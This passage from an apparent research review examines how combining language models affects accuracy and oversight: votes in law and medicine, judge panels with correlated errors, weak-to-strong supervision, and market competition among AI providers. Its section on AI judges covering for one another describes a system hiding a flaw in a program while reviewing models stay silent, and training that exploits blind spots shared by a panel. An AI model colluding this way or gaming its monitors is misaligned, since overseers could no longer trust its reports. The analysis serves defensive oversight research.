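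Suppose a company wants 85% accuracy from these two models. If it escalates questions at random, each escalation raises the expected number of right answers by 0.921 − 0.748 = 0.173, so the company has to escalate 59% of them. If it could escalate only questions that GPT-5 nano gets wrong, each escalation would add 0.921 right answers, and 11% would be enough. The second figure is optimistic because it assumes that Opus does as well on those questions as on the rest, and they are probably harder for Opus too.

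In this calculation, the benefit of escalation also depended heavily on how informative the cheap model's uncertainty was. When Chen added noise to the confidence signal until it was almost useless, the advantage over random escalation fell from 12.1 points to 1.2. Escalation brought accuracy close to the strong model's at a lower price, but the test didn't show that two models could beat the stronger one.

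### Votes on law and medicine

Two studies compared a vote of many models with the best single model on professional questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions that law students and lawyers wrote and experts reviewed. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used questions from medical exams and similar sources. The last row of the table is calculated from the number of answer options.

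| | Colombian law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 | 12 |
| Questions | 305 | 3,076 |
| Best single model | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| At least one right if all guessed at random | 98.7% | about 97% |

On questions about Colombian law, a vote among the models did much better than the average model, which was right about 75% of the time. But four individual models beat the vote, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. The weakest models were right less than 60% of the time. When several models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option, so they often outvoted the stronger models.

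Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answer, but that no unsupervised method of combining them can recover it. The 98.4% is weak evidence of collective knowledge, since 15 random guessers would do as well. Their claim about combining models is also too broad, because they tested only an equal vote of all 15. A vote among the best three or four, or one that gave more weight to accurate models, might have done better.

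There were only five questions that none of the 15 models answered correctly, and at least some of these failures had more to do with the test than with the models. One question depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.

In the medical test, the difference between the vote and the best model was small enough to be chance, but the vote cost 10.2 times as much because all 12 models answered every question. Nananukul and Kejriwal then tried every possible group of models to find the best vote. A group of four reached 89.4%, at 3.1 times the cost of the best model. This gain of 1.1 points, or about 34 questions, overstates what a hospital could expect, because the researchers picked the best of 495 possible groups of four using the same questions they scored it on.

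A hospital trying to save money could instead use one cheaper model. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 86.8% of the medical questions correctly at about a seventh of the best model's price. It beat a vote of all six smaller models in the study, which got 85.1% right.

A vote among just three models can also be less accurate than the best of the three. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from the pool of 15. The vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on a difficult test, and 2 points less accurate on easier questions.

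### What a checker or a new draft can add

Combining models can give very different results when something other than the models can check whether an answer is right. For example, a program that sorts a list is easy to test even if it was hard to write.

If each attempt at a problem independently has a 5% chance of success, a hundred attempts will include at least one success 99.4% of the time. A majority vote would almost certainly fail, because about 95 of the attempts would be wrong, but a reliable checker could pick out a correct one and bring the overall success rate close to 99.4%.

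A checker can also raise the limit on accuracy set by the co-failure rate. That rate describes a fixed set of answers, but models given feedback on why their attempts failed can write new ones, which may include a right answer even if none of the earlier attempts did.

The checker has to be accurate, particularly on hard problems. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, it will accept about five correct answers and one wrong one from the hundred attempts. If each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, it will accept about ten wrong answers for every correct one.

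Writing a new answer from several drafts can exceed the ceiling on selection, even without a checker, because the new answer can be right when every draft is wrong. Suppose a tax question needs two calculations, and each of two models gets a different one right. Selecting either model's final answer would fail, but a model that reads both drafts could combine the correct calculations. It could also combine the wrong ones or, on another question, spoil a draft that was already right. Mixture-of-agents, which combines drafts this way, can therefore do better than selection but doesn't guarantee a better answer.

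### A solver for visual puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A solver can partly check a proposed rule by testing it on the example pairs. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, describes systems that use this feedback to improve their solutions repeatedly. One system, by the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31.

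*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, February 2026) reported a verified score of 72.9% on the benchmark, at $38.99 per puzzle. Its solver makes separate attempts that treat the puzzle as text, as an image or as a programming problem. A judge model then reads the reasoning behind all the attempts together and chooses among the answers. Unlike a vote, the judge can select a right answer that only a few attempts reached.

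Land compares this result with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, which the paper calls the best standalone models. The Gemini figure looks like the score of Poetiq's system, since ARC Prize reports 31% for the model alone. Land's result is still 18.7 points higher than GPT-5.2 Pro's.

Land credits the solver's success to the varied forms of reasoning and to the judge. This result is therefore good evidence for making varied attempts and choosing carefully among them, but weaker evidence that the attempts need to come from rival companies' models. Land also found that prescriptive instructions and repeated refinement made the attempts more alike and lowered the score. Refinement helped Poetiq's system, though, so its benefit probably depends on how a system uses the feedback.

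Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think overtook the solver within days, scoring 84.6% according to the software company IntuitionLabs. IntuitionLabs also lists later scores of 95.1% and 97.9% for systems that outside groups built around existing models. A new model can quickly overtake an elaborate combination of older ones, but developers can then build a new combination around it.

### Five small models and an automatic score

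*Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested whether small models could replace a large one when a program scores their work. The tasks came from 22 past machine-learning competitions and included classifying leaves and predicting taxi fares. The five small models came from Alibaba, Mistral, IBM, Google and Meta.

In each round, every model receives the best program so far, notes on what to try next and a list of recent failures. Each model writes a new program, and the system runs all five on practice data. The best new program replaces the current best if it scores higher. After 200 rounds, the researchers scored the final program once on test data that the search had not used. The table shows how much of the starting program's error each search removed.

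| | Error removed | Programs written | Cost per competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models together | 38.1% | 1,000 | $1.42 |
| Best small model alone (Qwen 3.5 9B) | 27.6% | 200 | $0.41 |
| Average small model alone | 12.2% | 200 | $0.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 200 | $0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 41.4% | 200 | $1.90 |

Together, the five small models clearly beat their average member and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Their lead over the best small model is less certain. They did better in 13 of the 20 competitions where both had a score, which could easily happen by chance, and they wrote five times as many programs as a single model. A fairer comparison would have let one small model write five programs in every round.

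There is some evidence that the mixture itself helped. Fifty-nine percent of the improvements built on a program by a different member. On a separate task, making a small program run faster, none of the five models achieved more than a negligible improvement alone, but together they reduced the running time by 8% or 11%, depending on how much feedback they received. The separate runs included at least as many programs in total, but they couldn't build on one another, so sharing may have mattered more than the differences between the models.

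The checker made even a very unreliable model useful. Only about 8% of the programs that Mistral's model wrote alone ran without failing, yet it contributed 21% of the group's total improvement. In a majority vote, such a model would mostly have added wrong votes. Here, the system discarded its failures, so they did little harm beyond the resources they used, and all five models built on its rare successes.

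### Dangerous errors in radiology

A wrong answer that delays cancer treatment is worse than one that leads to an unnecessary blood test. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues therefore scored safety separately from accuracy in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026). A radiologist labelled every answer option for 200 written radiology questions. A *high-risk error* is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement if a doctor acted on it.

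The study tested 34 models individually and four fixed groups of three models that decided by vote. The table shows results for two of the groups, each with models from three companies, when the models answered from their own knowledge.

| | Accuracy | High-risk errors | All three chose the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 73.5% | 12.0% | |
| Three mid-sized models | 86.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
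| Three large models | 85.5% | 7.5% | 7.0% |

The groups made far fewer high-risk errors than the average single model, but the 34 models included very small ones, which made the average easy to beat. Wind and colleagues also compared each group with its own best member, under three conditions that differed in the reference material supplied. On average, voting did worse than the best member on accuracy, high-risk errors and *dangerous overconfidence*, which counts risky wrong answers that a model gives consistently when asked repeatedly. This comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because the best member was chosen in hindsight.

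Accuracy was also a poor guide to the two groups' safety. The large models gave only two fewer right answers than the mid-sized ones, but they made 15 high-risk errors, compared with nine. With 200 questions, the difference in high-risk errors could be due to chance, but a hospital that looked only at accuracy would have missed it.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly and taking its most common answer helped even less than voting across models. When eight models did this without reference material, usually answering each question 20 times, their high-risk error rate fell only from 9.4% to 9.1%. Many of the high-risk errors came from the same few questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the 34 models made a high-risk error, too many for a vote to correct.

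Giving the models better information made a much larger difference. When they also received a short explanation written by clinicians, average accuracy rose to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so these results are an upper limit on what good evidence could do. When the models instead received passages that a search system retrieved from a radiology website, high-risk errors fell only to 9.6%.

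Disagreements can still be useful, as they were with separately written programs. The vote of the three mid-sized models was wrong on 27 questions, and the models disagreed on 18 of these. A hospital that sent every disagreement to a radiologist could have caught those 18 errors, though the radiologist would also have had to review questions that the vote got right. For the three large models, disagreement would have given a warning on 15 of 29 errors, but all three gave the same wrong answer on the other 14.

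## Panels of language models that check other models

Developers also use language models to judge what other models write or do. Researchers call a model in this role a *judge*, and several judges that vote on the quality or safety of another model's output form a *judge panel*.

Researchers use models to check other models mainly because there are too many responses for people to grade. *AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna et al., 2026) tested how 20 models behaved in 1,249 situations where an agent with access to tools might cause harm. Each response needed three labels: whether the model had recognized the risk, what kind of action it took, and whether the action was safe. At a minute per label, a person would need about 1,250 hours to assign all of the almost 75,000 labels. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes a safety test from the non-profit association MLCommons that also relies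 on automatic grading, and adds that it is hard to get repeatable judgements from people.

A single judge might favour systems from its own developer, so MLCommons scores its test with a jury of several models. Condorcet's theorem gives another reason to use a panel, since a vote should correct most mistakes if judges from different companies make different ones. But Ghosh and colleagues report that the jury's mistakes were still the largest source of error they had observed in the test's scores.

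A judge can miss a harmful output or flag a harmless one, and the voting rule affects which error happens more often. Suppose each of three judges misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table compares independent misses with a shared blind spot, where all three judges miss the same 4% of harmful outputs and each separately misses another 6%. False alarms are independent in both cases.

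| | Missed, independent errors | Missed, shared blind spot | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| At least two of three must object | 2.8% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| One objection is enough | 0.1% | 4.0% | 14.3% |

MLCommons chose a rule that rarely passes a harmful response as safe, and accepted many false alarms. In the example, flagging a response whenever any judge objects cuts misses by 99% if the judges err independently, but by only 60% if they share the blind spot. Adding more judges with the same blind spot could not bring the miss rate below 4%.

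### Nine judges on questions with known answers

Kohli measured how much independent information a panel of nine language-model judges provides. The judges came from seven developers: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets.

Three of the datasets test language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. For all three, the right answer is the one that most of 100 people chose. In the fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses to a request, which is closer to a judge's usual work.

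| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted if judges erred independently | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |

The panel beat the best judge by two items in 1,000 on MNLI and lost to it on the other datasets. Kohli notes that an influential 2024 study in favour of panels, by Verga and colleagues, had compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat. Kohli identified the best judge for each dataset in hindsight. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B did best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so an overseer who used one model throughout would not have had the best judge on every dataset.

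The predictions come from simulated votes in which each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others. Kohli allowed for difficulty by sorting the inference items into three levels by how much people disagreed about them. This measure is crude because the items people disagree about are not always the ones that are hard for models. Some of the 22-point shortfall on MNLI may therefore come from items that are hard for every judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's argument about separately written programs.

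Some items are also ambiguous, and their "right" answer is only the more popular one, but this does not explain most of the overlap. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 290 of those answers (90.9%) were correct. If the judges had erred independently, only about one unanimous answer in 5,000 would have been wrong. A person could have caught 251 of the panel's 280 errors by reviewing every item on which the judges disagreed, but there were 681 such items.

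Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges' votes and, separately, using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on any dataset. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more alike and the panel's accuracy on MNLI fell to 69.2%.

Panels of safety monitors may have the same weakness, but this is an inference from other tasks, namely language inference and choosing between responses. A little direct evidence supports it. *aipsy-judge* (2026) cites a study of chatbot safety for people with psychosis in which the best single judge scored 0.75 on a measure of agreement and the jury scored 0.74. It also warns against averaging judges' scores when one judge is an outlier on safety. A judge that regularly rates dangerous replies as harmless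 pulls the average in the same direction each time, so its errors don't cancel out.

### Judges that favour similar models

A model's developer can avoid using that model to grade itself, but another company's judge may still favour it if the two models make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a similarity measure that they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It is

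(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

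Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28. An older measure counted two models as agreeing whenever both were wrong, even if they chose different answers. CAPA also uses the probability that a model gives each option, so two models that give the same option 51% and 49% no longer count as disagreeing completely.

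Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. The models answered every question twice, once by choosing from options and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate and how similar the models were. The judges then decided whether the free-form answers were correct, without seeing the official solutions.

Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain much of this, because the more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, and all nine were statistically significant. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice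 version (41% against 51%).

A judge can be biased toward a model without recognizing it as related. If both make the same factual error, the judge will mark the model's wrong answer as right, and it may reject another model's correct answer. Excluding the judge's own developer from a ranking doesn't remove this bias, because models from other developers can share the judge's errors.

Judges can also favour a style of writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested judges from four model families on choices between two responses, and found that judges from all four favoured responses from their own family. It links much of this preference to how probable the judge finds the response's wording, and shows that changing a panel's members can change its decisions.

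A mixed panel can dilute a judge's preference for its own company's models, because one judge's vote matters only when the others are divided. Shang and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also among the models under test. To check for bias, they regraded 250 responses from each of four models, replacing the judge from that model's company with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of actions labelled safe fell for all four models, by 0.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Favouritism could explain these falls, but each was small enough to be chance.

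### What a weaker model can teach a stronger one

Models also oversee other models during training, by labelling the examples those models learn from. If AI systems become better than people at some task, their supervisors may be weaker than they are. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels could be more accurate than the weaker model, an effect called *weak-to-strong generalization*. The usual explanation is that the labels bring out knowledge the stronger model already has.

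Goel and colleagues tested whether the supervisor also contributes knowledge. They paired four small models, as supervisors, with three larger ones and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. On average, the larger models started at 75.1% accuracy, and the supervisors, which had already been trained for the task, reached 79.2%. After learning from the supervisors' labels, the larger models reached 82.5%.

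The improvement was larger on tasks where the two models' errors were less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Two models with similar accuracy can be right on different examples, and a supervisor can correct few of its student's mistakes if it makes the same ones.

To separate the two explanations, Goel and colleagues also trained the larger models on the true answers, and these models reached 86.3% accuracy. On the cases that they still got wrong but the weak supervisor got right, the students trained on the supervisor's labels were correct 42.2% of the time. This suggests that the students had learned something from the supervisor that the true answers had not brought out, though some of their correct answers may be luck, especially on tasks with only two options. If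 a student could combine everything it could learn from either source, its accuracy would reach 89.2%.

Such differences between models may be getting rarer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, which fits what Kim and colleagues found on two leaderboards. Questions that are hard for all models can also raise CAPA scores, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions and think difficulty explains little of the trend. Their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests. Nobody has yet tested whether making a model less similar to others, without making it worse, would make it a better judge.

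### Judges from different companies

In Kohli's panel, choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors on MNLI was only 0.047 higher within a company than across companies, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

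Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93. Losing two judges alone would have reduced it to about 2.09. The rest of the drop came from a higher average correlation, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

Shang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for combining models from different companies. They had people label 243 responses and tested every three-judge panel from a pool of five judges. The two most accurate panels each used models from three companies. The table shows the four best panels, all five judges together, and the best judge alone. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies and the number of ties.

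| Judges | Companies | Accuracy, excluding ties | Right verdicts out of 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 78.4% | 181 |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 74.7% | 174 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 74.4% | 166 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 73.8% | 175 |
| All five | 3 | 76.5% | 173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 1 | 74.1% | 180 |

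This is weak evidence. With 243 responses, the 0.3-point gap between the second and third panels is too small to be meaningful. Four of the ten possible panels used models from three companies, so a random ranking would put two of them in the top two places 13% of the time. The other two three-company panels, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse than both two-company panels in the table. Every three-company panel also had to include Gemini, the only Google model and the best single judge, so its accuracy may explain part of the top two panels' success.

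The accuracies also leave out ties, which single judges don't have. Across all 243 responses, the best panel gave one more correct verdict than Gemini alone, and the panel that Shang and colleagues chose for their benchmark gave six fewer. These results don't show that a mixed panel beats the best single judge, although a tie is still useful if a person then looks at the case.

Using a different kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster at grading. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the pattern was much the same for a second decision model from another vendor. Some of the shared errors could come from the task, for example from unwritten conventions that the human graders followed, and the study couldn't distinguish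 this from the effects of similar training.

### Could AI judges cover for one another?

More capable AI systems might deliberately deceive people, and a system meant to check another might help it do so. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can readily prevent such collusion. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, collusion becomes harder as the systems' abilities, knowledge, situations and roles vary more, especially if some of them are auditors, competitors or red teams (testers who look for weaknesses). Adding more systems can make it harder still. Drexler also thinks developers have practical reasons to arrange systems this way.

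Suppose an AI system hides a flaw in a program and ten others review it. The deception works only if every reviewer that notices the flaw stays silent. If all ten notice it and each independently has a 90% chance of staying silent, there is still a 65% chance that at least one will report it. The first system also may not know what the reviewers have been told to look for.

Critics reply that very capable systems wouldn't decide independently. If each can predict what the others will do, and all gain from deceiving people, they could cooperate without communicating. How likely this is depends on whether the systems have lasting goals that the deception would serve. A reviewer that answers one narrow question and remembers nothing afterwards probably has little to gain. Similar models might predict one another more easily, and Goel and colleagues suggest that similarity could help agents scheme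 together as well as cooperate usefully. This is a reason to prefer varied reviewers even if their ordinary errors overlap.

Shared blind spots are harder to deal with because they can arise without communication or a common goal. Kohli's nine judges agreed on 29 wrong answers without any reason to deceive anyone. If all ten reviewers miss the flaw in the program, the overseer sees ten approvals, just as if they had noticed it and stayed silent. Giving the reviewers different information may help some of them notice the flaw, but different roles won't help if none of them can recognize it.

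Training can make blind spots more dangerous. If a developer trains a model to score well with a fixed panel, the training rewards safe outputs but also unsafe ones that all the judges rate as safe. MLCommons keeps the make-up of its jury secret for a related reason. A developer who knew the judges could use them to filter a system's responses and get a perfect score even though the system was still unsafe.

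### What to measure before trusting a panel

An overseer should test a panel on cases with known answers and count how often every judge misses the same harmful output. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because harmful outputs may be rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a panel that approves everything is 99% accurate.

The overseer can plant errors, since real examples may be scarce. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses corrupted factual claims to find where judges tend to miss the same falsehoods. When the risk of a shared error is high, its method checks the panel's approval against evidence instead of relying on the judges' agreement.

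The test has to include enough harmful cases. If at least one judge catches each of 300 harmful cases, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar cases would get past all the judges. With 30 cases, the limit is about 10%.

Measuring accuracy separately for unanimous and divided votes is also useful. Shang and colleagues' five judges were right on 84 of 86 responses when they all agreed, but on 89 of 140 (64%) when only a majority did. On labels that said only whether an action was safe, divided panels were right 63% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so a panel would probably do better on ordinary ones.

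Kohli recommends caution about a panel's results if its effective number of independent judges is less than half its actual number of judges. This rule is a better guide to wasted money than to safety, because a panel can fail it while providing more information than one that passes. At the average correlation Kohli found on MNLI, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and pass, while nine are equivalent to 2.2 and fail.

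The overseer should then compare the panel with the best single judge, using one set of cases to choose that judge and another to make the comparison. Both should have the same false-alarm rate, since a panel that acts on any objection can catch more harm just by flagging more outputs. If the panel does no better, the money for extra judges might be better spent on a different kind of check, such as running the code, looking up the sources or asking a person.

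## Whether competition makes providers serve their users

An AI provider can have a reason to give bad advice. For example, a drug company that sponsors a medical chatbot would like doctors to prescribe its drugs. Competition might keep such a provider honest because its users can leave, or it might push the provider to flatter and deceive users to win them back. Most research on this question uses mathematical models of markets.

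*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) has the most hopeful result. It proves that competition can give a user almost all the benefit of a perfectly *aligned* system, meaning one that pursues exactly her aims, even if no provider offers such a system.

In their setting, a user has to choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts. Several AI systems have more information, but each provider has its own preferences about which action the user takes. The providers first fix how their systems will respond, as a company does when it releases a model. The user then learns how the systems behave, consults them and acts. The theorems describe *Nash equilibria*, situations where no provider can gain by changing its system while the others keep theirs.

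The main condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to the user's. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the user of action *a* when the facts are *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) its value to provider *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant *c*, such that

| *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ *ε*

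for every action and every state of the facts. The set of all such mixes is the *convex hull* of the providers' aims, so the user's aims have to lie inside it or within *ε* of it.

### Two providers with opposite biases

Suppose a doctor chooses between drugs A and B. Each is right for half of her patients. She can't tell which patients need which drug, but two AI systems from different providers can. She gets 10 points for the right drug and none for the wrong one. Both providers value the patients' health as much as she does, but Provider A also gets 12 points from a sponsor whenever she prescribes drug A, and Provider B gets 12 points whenever she prescribes drug B. The average of the two providers' payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 6, so the condition holds exactly, with weights of one half, *c* = −6 and *ε* = 0.

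| Advice the doctor follows | Doctor | Provider A | Provider B | Both providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drug A | 5 | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Always drug B | 5 | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Whichever drug is right | 10 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

If Provider A were the only provider, it would always recommend drug A, and the doctor could do no better by guessing. Now suppose she can measure how accurate both systems are and uses the better one. While she follows Provider A's biased advice, Provider B gets only 5 points, but it could win her over with honest advice and get 16.

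The same argument rules out every other kind of bad advice. The providers' combined payoff is twice the doctor's payoff plus 12, so if she gets less than 10, they get less than 32. At least one provider then gets less than 16 and would gain by switching to honest advice, so the doctor gets the full 10 points in any equilibrium. Collina and colleagues' general proof works the same way, using the weights in the condition.

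Opposite biases are not enough if the providers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer when two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who expects to be the only adviser reveals nothing, because the judge will then convict everybody. A defence lawyer with the same expectation vouches for all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. Half of the people he vouches for are innocent, so the judge, who acquits when the odds are even, acquits them all. She reaches the right verdict in two thirds of cases, the same as if she convicted everybody. When the lawyers take each other into account, she reaches the right verdict every time in equilibrium.

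### Two providers with the same bias

Now suppose the maker of drug A sponsors both providers. Any mix of their aims equals the doctor's payoff plus 12 points whenever she prescribes drug A. Adding the best constant, −6, to the mix still leaves an error of 6 points. The theorem guarantees the doctor her payoff with an aligned system minus 2*ε*. Here that is 10 − 12 = −2 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

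Both systems can now recommend drug A to everybody, and each provider gets 17 points. If one provider switched to honest advice, the doctor would choose its system, but the provider would get only 16 points. Adding ten more providers with the same sponsor would not change this. Honest advice from both would also be an equilibrium, because the doctor would ignore whichever system became less accurate, but neither provider would gain by switching first.

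A third provider with the opposite bias, even a small one, would restore the condition. If it gets 3 points for each prescription of drug B, weighting its aims by 0.8 and the others' by 0.2 cancels the biases, since 0.8 × 3 = 0.2 × 12. This provider would also gain by giving honest advice, and the doctor would choose it.

### What the theorems assume

A user who evaluates all the systems and then uses only the best one, as the doctor does, loses at most 2*ε* compared with having an aligned system. The same bound holds if she consults all of them for every decision, provided that an aligned system could lead her to the best action.

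The remaining theorem covers a less calculating user, who honestly reports her beliefs in every round of conversation and usually picks the action that looks best. It requires that her own information becomes less useful once she has the systems' information. It also adds further losses, and the bound on them shrinks very slowly as conversations get longer. The published formula requires more than 100 trillion rounds to ensure, with 95% probability, that she can estimate the value of two actions to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations might reach this accuracy much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

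All three forms assume that the user knows how each system behaves and can work out how much it would help her. They also assume that providers reach an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute. The providers in the model care only about what the user does and earn nothing from being chosen.

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could hold even without opposing sponsors, if every provider tries to serve the user but makes its own random errors. Errors in different directions then cancel in the average. But by their formula, this takes many providers. With ten possible actions and ten states of the facts, it takes 415 to be 95% sure that *ε* is at most 0.1, and the user could still lose 0.2. Fewer may be enough in practice, especially with unequal weights. The calculation also assumes that the providers' errors are independent, although rival language models often make the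 same mistakes.

### How well mixtures matched people's preferences

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues gave one OpenAI model 100 differently worded sets of instructions and treated each version as a separate provider. The versions rated 1,000 ethical scenarios and a collection of films. Their ratings were compared with the same model's ratings under the original instructions for the scenarios, and with the average human rating for the films. The best weighted mix had a squared error 52% lower than the best single version's on the scenarios and 71% lower on the films. An unweighted average, however, did worse than the best single version on the films. On opinion polls, mixtures of nine language models' answers also matched individual people better than any one model did.

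The experiments are good evidence that a mixture can fit someone's preferences better than its members can. They are weaker evidence that the condition holds in a real market, because differently worded instructions don't represent companies' commercial interests. The theorems also limit the largest error over all actions and facts, while the experiments measured the average error, which can be small even if the mixture is badly wrong in a few cases.

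Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for three small markets with up to five or six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider helped her considerably.

### Better data can leave more users badly served

Competition can have a different effect when providers want as many users as possible and the users differ. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example in which three music services predict whether each user will like a new song. Each user picks a service that predicts correctly for them, or picks at random if several do or none does.

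At first the services know only that 60% of users will like the song. A single service would predict that everybody likes it and be wrong for 40%, which is the *Bayes risk*, the lowest error any one predictor can achieve with the available data. With three services, two predict that everybody will like the song, and each gets 30% of the users. The third predicts that nobody will and gets the other 40%, more than the one third it would get by agreeing with its rivals, so every user can find a service that predicts their taste correctly.

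Then the services learn each user's age. Half of the users are older, and 40% of them like the song, compared with 80% of the younger half. For older users, the services still split, two against one. For younger users, all three predict that they will like it, because a service that predicted otherwise would win only 20% of them instead of a third. The younger users who dislike the song, 10% of all users, now have no service that predicts their taste correctly.

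| | Without age data | With age data |
|---|---|---|
| Users a single service gets wrong | 40% | 30% |
| Users that all three services get wrong | 0% | 10% |

The better data make each service more accurate but leave more users badly served. The users are still better off with three services than with one. In this kind of market, a minority within a group gets a service of its own only if its share of the group exceeds one divided by the number of services. Six services would therefore be enough to serve the younger users who dislike the song. In simulations of competition between image classifiers, Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that better data could make users worse off.

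The result depends on users knowing which service is right for them. If the services' predictions stayed the same but users picked a service at random, the age data would reduce the error from 47% to 33%. People can easily tell whether they like a song, but a patient usually can't tell which of three diagnoses is correct.

### Winning the users that rivals get wrong

In Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, users whom no firm serves accurately don't buy from anybody. When there are two firms, a firm's market share is

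½ × (its accuracy + the share of users for whom it alone is right).

Suppose a rival's model is right for 80% of users. A firm that copies it splits those users with the rival and gets 40% of the market. If the firm instead builds a model that is right for only 70% of users, including 15% whom the rival gets wrong, its share is ½ × (0.70 + 0.15) = 42.5%, so it wins more customers than it would with the more accurate copy. The rival's share also rises, from 40% to 52.5%, because the firms now split fewer users. The share of users whom at least one firm serves well rises from 80% to 95%.

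Einav and Rosenfeld found that this share rose quickly in their experiments and reached its maximum with only a few firms. They argue that regulators should encourage firms to publish their models, so that rivals can see which users are badly served. In the music example, though, publication wouldn't help the younger users who dislike the song, because all three services already know about them but earn more by serving the majority.

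### When a new model helps

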